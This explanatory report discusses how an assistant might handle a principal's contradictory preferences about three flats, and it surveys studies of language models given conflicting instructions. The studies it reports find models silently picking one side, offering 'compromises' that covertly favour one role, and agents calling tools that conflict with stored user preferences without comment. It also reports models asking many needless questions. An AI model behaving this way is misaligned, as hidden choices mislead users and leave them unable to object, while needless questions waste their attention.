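Whether the assistant should ask depends mostly on the stakes. If the principal would get 30p less enjoyment from the wrong sandwich, guessing among three loses 20p on average, and almost any question is more trouble than that. A year's lease is plainly worth a question. Choosing one without telling the principal would be hard to defend even if the assistant happened to pick well, because the principal can't object to a decision they don't know about.

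A choice that the principal can reverse is less risky. The assistant can go ahead, then send a message explaining that the principal's answers conflicted and how to reverse the choice. If the principal can cancel a booking within a day for £10, a wrong guess costs them at most £10, provided they read the message in time.

Time pressure can prevent the assistant from asking. Suppose the principal is on an eight-hour flight and the letting agent wants an answer within the hour. If the agent will keep all three flats open until tomorrow for £50, and the principal lets the assistant spend that much, the assistant should probably pay. If the agent won't wait and the assistant refuses to choose, the principal may lose all three flats, an outcome they may like less than any of the repairs. The assistant should then rent one, preferably on terms that let the principal leave early, and explain at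 once what it did and why.

### Authority given in advance

The principal can also settle the matter before becoming hard to reach. Someone going abroad for six months might tell the assistant, "If my answers conflict, go by the commute." An assistant that then rents B is following an instruction, not imposing its own repair. Or the principal might say, "If I can't make up my mind, just pick one." The assistant can then choose without a rule, and drawing lots would be fair.

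The assistant should use this authority only for the kinds of decisions the principal had in mind. Someone who says "just pick one" about restaurants hasn't authorised a lease, and neither has someone who clicked past a sentence in the terms of service. People often accept a general rule and then choose against it, as they did in the experiments with axioms, so the assistant should test the rule with the principal before they leave. It could show them the flat the rule would have selected last month and ask whether they would have been happy with it.

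The problem is harder when the principal gives an instruction and later changes their mind. Suppose they phone from abroad and ask for C, although C has a longer commute than B. In Sugden's view, the later self has as much right to choose as the earlier one did. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) objects that his standard assumes people unsure of their future preferences will reject every kind of self-constraint. Some people do want to be held to a plan, such as someone who hands a friend their car keys before a party and wants the friend to refuse to give them back later.

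The assistant can ask at the start whether an instruction is a default or should stand even if the principal later objects. If the principal hasn't clearly asked for it to stand, the assistant should follow the later request. A principal who wanted to be bound can say so next time, but one who didn't would be left with an assistant that disobeys them. Even a clear request to be bound carries less weight once the principal has learned something new, such as that their office is moving.

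### How the question affects the answer

An assistant that asks the principal leaves the decision with them only if the way it asks doesn't determine the answer. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, which Infante and colleagues describe, some students received a coffee mug and stated the prices at which they would sell it. Others chose between a mug and money at various prices. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Infante and colleagues see no good reason for such a large difference, but they point out that it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

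An assistant could easily produce the same effect. If it says, "I've put you down for A, but you can switch to C," the principal may see A as something to lose and value it more than if all three flats had still been open.

The time of day can matter too. Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose late in the afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch. They were probably hungrier in the late afternoon, but that had little to do with how hungry they would be the following week. Similarly, a principal who has just had a miserable journey home may give more weight to the commute than they would on a Sunday.

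The assistant can't ask a perfectly neutral question about which flat the principal prefers, since it has to mention one flat first. It can ask again on another day with the flats in a different order. If the principal chooses the same flat each time, the order probably didn't determine the choice. If the answer changes, the assistant should tell the principal and let them choose with that in mind. If it relied on whichever version gave the answer it expected, it would be making the choice for the principal.

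### What a fair objection contains

A fair objection to the principal's three preferences might go like this:

"On Monday and again on Tuesday you told me you'd take A over B because it's cheaper and bigger, B over C because it's cheaper and closer to work, and C over A because it's closer and bigger. So whichever flat I rent, you've said you'd rather have one of the others. You could change one of those answers, or keep all three and just pick a flat. Which would you take if you could have any of them? If you'd like me to choose, what should I go by? The agent needs to know by Friday, and I won't sign anything before then unless you tell me to."

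The principal can check every statement in this objection against what they remember saying. The assistant repeats their reasons as well as their answers, so that they can correct either. It explains why the conflict matters for this decision, without calling the principal irrational. It doesn't suggest that any one of the preferences is mistaken, because it has no evidence of that. If it had evidence, such as a misread floor plan, it should say what it was.

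The principal also needs to know what will happen if they don't reply. Here the assistant won't sign anything, so the principal could lose the flats. If losing them would be worse than making a poor choice, the assistant should offer a different default, such as renting the flat with the shortest notice period, and ask the principal to agree to it now.

If the principal simply answers "C", the assistant should rent C and not bring up the cycle again unless the facts change or another decision depends on it.

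## What language models do with conflicting instructions

A fair objection to the principal's three answers is useful only if an assistant would make it. The closest tests of this give a language model conflicting instructions, or conflicting records of a user's wishes, then check whether its reply mentions the conflict.

### Five sentences or ten

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from 100 ordinary requests, such as writing an email or a review. GPT-4o added detailed requirements to each one, then wrote further requirements that contradicted these, and people checked the results. One instruction asks for an email requesting a product demonstration. The email must contain exactly five sentences and begin with "I hope this message finds you well", but the instruction later asks for at least ten sentences and an opening apology. GPT-4o wrote an email that began with the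 polite phrase, without mentioning the contradictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out both contradictions and asked which version the user wanted.

When the researchers asked outright whether an instruction contained a contradiction, the stronger models were usually right. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, while guessing would score about 49%. F1 falls when a model misses a contradiction or reports one that isn't there. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores imply that it missed very few but wrongly reported contradictions in about 26 of the 100 instructions that had none, compared with about 8 for DeepSeek-R1.

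The models made little use of this ability when the researchers only asked them to carry out the instructions. With one or two contradictions, GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving the conflict itself in 9%. Models acknowledged conflicts more often when the instructions contained more contradictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two contradictions and 64% with five or six. Someone whose preferences about three flats form a loop has only one inconsistency, so the figures for one or two contradictions are the relevant ones.

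He et al. also put the contradictory requirement either before or after the original, and found that models were more likely to follow whichever came later. A user who isn't told about the contradiction won't know that the order of their sentences may have affected which requirement the model followed.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to look for contradictions and ask about any it finds. He and colleagues tried this with four models:

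| Model | Asked when there was one contradiction | Asked when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84% | 22% |

Without the extra prompt, none of the four models asked about a single contradiction more than 7% of the time, so the prompt worked. But if one instruction in ten contained a contradiction, GPT-4o with the prompt would ask 96 useful questions and 360 needless ones over 1,000 instructions, and most users would soon stop reading them.

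### Two roles with equal authority

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, tested less clear-cut conflicts. They gave five small and mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two opposed roles in the same prompt and no rule for choosing between them. The eight pairs of roles included buyer and seller, and risk-taker and risk-avoider. Each pair came with 20 tasks, 10 weighted towards each role.

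When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models recognised the conflict 72% of the time. While doing the tasks, they stated it in only 22% of their answers. Another 36% of answers mentioned some tension without calling the roles incompatible, and the remaining 42% mentioned none.

Forty-five percent of the answers took one side, 30% offered a compromise and 23% gave a separate response for each role. Only 2% were refusals or questions about which role to take.

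The researchers also tested whether the compromises were in the middle by having another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, score every answer from −2 (fully in line with one role) to +2 (fully in line with the other). To check the scale, they gave the models one role at a time, and the average scores for the two roles in a pair differed by 2.6 to 3.8 points. For two of the pairs, they could also check the difference without a judge. Models used 12 to 19 digits per 100 words as a quantitative analyst and fewer than 3 as a plain-speaking explainer. They offered a smaller share of the asking price as a buyer than as a seller.

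By this measure, 35% of the apparent compromises leaned to one side. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a second judge, GLM-5.2, put it at 54%, and because each task favoured one role, so some lean in individual answers is to be expected. But the tasks can't explain a lean that mostly goes one way. In the buyer and seller pair, 62% of compromises favoured the buyer and 7% the seller, though someone reading one of those answers would think the advice was balanced.

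Order mattered here too, but in a different direction from He and colleagues' test. When the buyer's role came first, the average score for that pair was −0.99, close to halfway between neutral and fully on the buyer's side. When the seller's role came first, it was −0.17. Across all eight pairs, the role that came first had only a slight advantage.

Both experiments are about instructions or roles, where a contradiction can be easier to see than in a preference cycle. A careful reader can tell from the instructions alone that no email can have exactly five sentences and at least ten, but the principal's three answers about the flats conflict only when an assistant considers them together. A model that doesn't mention the contradiction about the email might be even less likely to mention the cycle. Or it might take the cycle more seriously, because a lease matters more than the length of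 an email. Neither experiment can show which is more likely, and the models in both are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

### Stronger models and users' own preferences

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 4,320 problems about choosing flats, scheduling meetings and similar tasks. In some problems, one comparison was missing from a group's preferences. The model was supposed to choose an option if it was best whichever way that comparison went, and to ask otherwise. In other problems, no option met all the requirements, and the model was supposed to propose the least disruptive permitted change to the requirements.

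GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in the half of the problems where it already had enough information to act. It got 14% of those problems wrong, but less than 1% of the problems where it needed to ask or propose a change. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness, with 468 of its 551 errors on problems where it should have acted.

This looks like the opposite of GPT-4o's silence, but the tests differ. Li and colleagues listed asking a question among the permitted responses, much as He and colleagues did in their extra prompt, and both got needless questions. Much of the problem went away when the prompt specified what an answer had to contain. In a separate set of paired problems, only one problem in each pair needed a question or a change. GPT-6 Astra got both problems right in 77% of pairs with the original wording and 98% with the clearer wording.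 So a strong model can tell whether a gap in someone's preferences affects the decision, at least when the prompt tells it to consider this.

An assistant usually gets no such hint. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, again including Claude Sonnet 5. The models received notes about simulated users, followed by an everyday request that didn't mention any conflict. The notes disagreed in one of three ways: a preference depended on the setting, a habit kept changing, or two sources contradicted each other. Two other language models graded the replies out of 20, and none of the five averaged as much as 15. All five were better at recognising the conflict than at asking the question that would resolve it.

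Cases involving changing habits were the hardest. In one, a user whose sleep schedule keeps shifting asks how to handle sleep across the off-season and a deployment. In cases like this, the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for accuracy about the user's history, but only about 0.7 for asking questions. They could describe every reversal and still recommend a fixed routine, as if the latest change would last. The marking scheme rewards asking questions, and the users were invented, but of all these tests, this one comes closest to a principal whose own wishes conflict.

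Many assistants don't reread old conversations but rely on software that extracts notes from them. Yang and colleagues also found that one such system, Letta, kept the whole conflict in 92% of cases, while another, MemOS, kept it in only 46%. An assistant can't object to an inconsistency if its notes contain only one side. The researchers also had three of the models choose a kind of response before writing it, such as committing to an answer, asking a question, or suggesting a trial that the user could reverse. In all three, the confidence of the advice then matched the evidence better.

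Some preferences don't exist until the assistant shows the user something. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests models with simulated shoppers and travellers who may want something unavailable, or discover a new wish when they see an option that satisfies it. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Prompting the models to reason about what they didn't know made no real difference.

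Silence is riskier when the model acts as well as writes. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested conflicts between users' stored preferences and a developer's written procedures. For example, a user's notes might forbid changing a database without their approval, while the procedure called for changing it at once. In 1,383 runs, three open-weight models said nothing about the conflict in 89% of responses and stopped to ask in 5.9%. When a model called a tool, it almost never wrote anything alongside the call. It could still report the conflict afterwards, but that would be too late if the user couldn't undo the change. The results show how rarely such models speak up before acting, but they don't show how the models treat one person's inconsistent wishes, because the conflicts were between a user and a developer.

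### What developers' rules say

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes a chain of command that it wants its models to follow, covering its own rules and applicable instructions from developers and users. Ranking the parties doesn't help when the conflicting instructions come from the same user. In that case, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones, followed by later ones over earlier ones.

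Following the later instruction makes sense when someone changes their mind. A user who asks for five sentences and an hour later for ten presumably wants ten. It makes less sense when both requests are in one message, because the user probably hasn't noticed the contradiction. In the case of the flats, an assistant following this rule would drop the principal's oldest preference. If it had asked about A and B first, it would rent B, and if it had asked about B and C first, it would rent C. The principal never meant the order of the assistant's questions to affect the choice of flat.

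*Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic's guidance includes advice on serving several principals at once. Askell and colleagues distinguish between a request and the goal behind it, a distinction that is more useful when one person contradicts themselves. If the email is for a busy developer, five sentences probably serve the goal better than ten. The case of the three flats is harder because the principal's goals produced the loop.

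### Agreement without shared preferences

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) show why a principal may be wrong to trust an assistant even if its recommendations have always matched the principal's own choices. In their mathematical model, an assistant first interprets the options, perhaps wrongly, and then recommends whichever comes highest in its own consistent ranking. For example, someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the assistant, which has a broader idea of economics than they do, picks one from a political science journal.

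Write S for the options on offer and I(S) for what the assistant takes them to be. The model requires only that adding options never makes the assistant lose sight of one it was already considering:

if S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T)

Suppose the principal ranks the flats consistently, in the order A, B, C. The assistant ranks them C, A, B, but it mistakes flat C for flat B.

| Flats on offer | What the assistant considers | It recommends | The principal would choose |
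|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | A | A |
| A and C | A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | B |
| A, B and C | A and B | A | A |

The assistant always recommends the flat the principal would have wanted, although its own favourite is the one they like least. If an update taught it to tell C from B, it would start recommending C, so understanding the options better would make it worse at choosing for this principal.

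The principal could discover the mistake by offering C alone, since the assistant would recommend B. Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations reveal the assistant's whole ranking if the assistant meets a stricter condition, treating one set of options as part of another only when it is. The assistant in the example fails this condition because it treats C alone and B alone as the same set. Even an assistant that meets the condition can confuse the flats if it swaps their names consistently, so a principal who knows its ranking may still get the wrong flat.

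If a principal has cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, an assistant that reads the options correctly and applies a single ranking must disagree with at least one of the three answers. If the principal always follows the assistant's advice, their choices will look consistent but will reflect the assistant's ranking.

Language models may not have a single ranking to apply. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies in models' judgements, which depended on how the researchers asked. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that when a model's choices form a cycle, it may be switching between several consistent rankings, like the academic adviser whose favourite meeting place depended on the day. A single answer would not show this switching. A principal who asked such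 a model to resolve their cycle on Monday and again on Tuesday could get a different flat each time, with a confident explanation for each choice.
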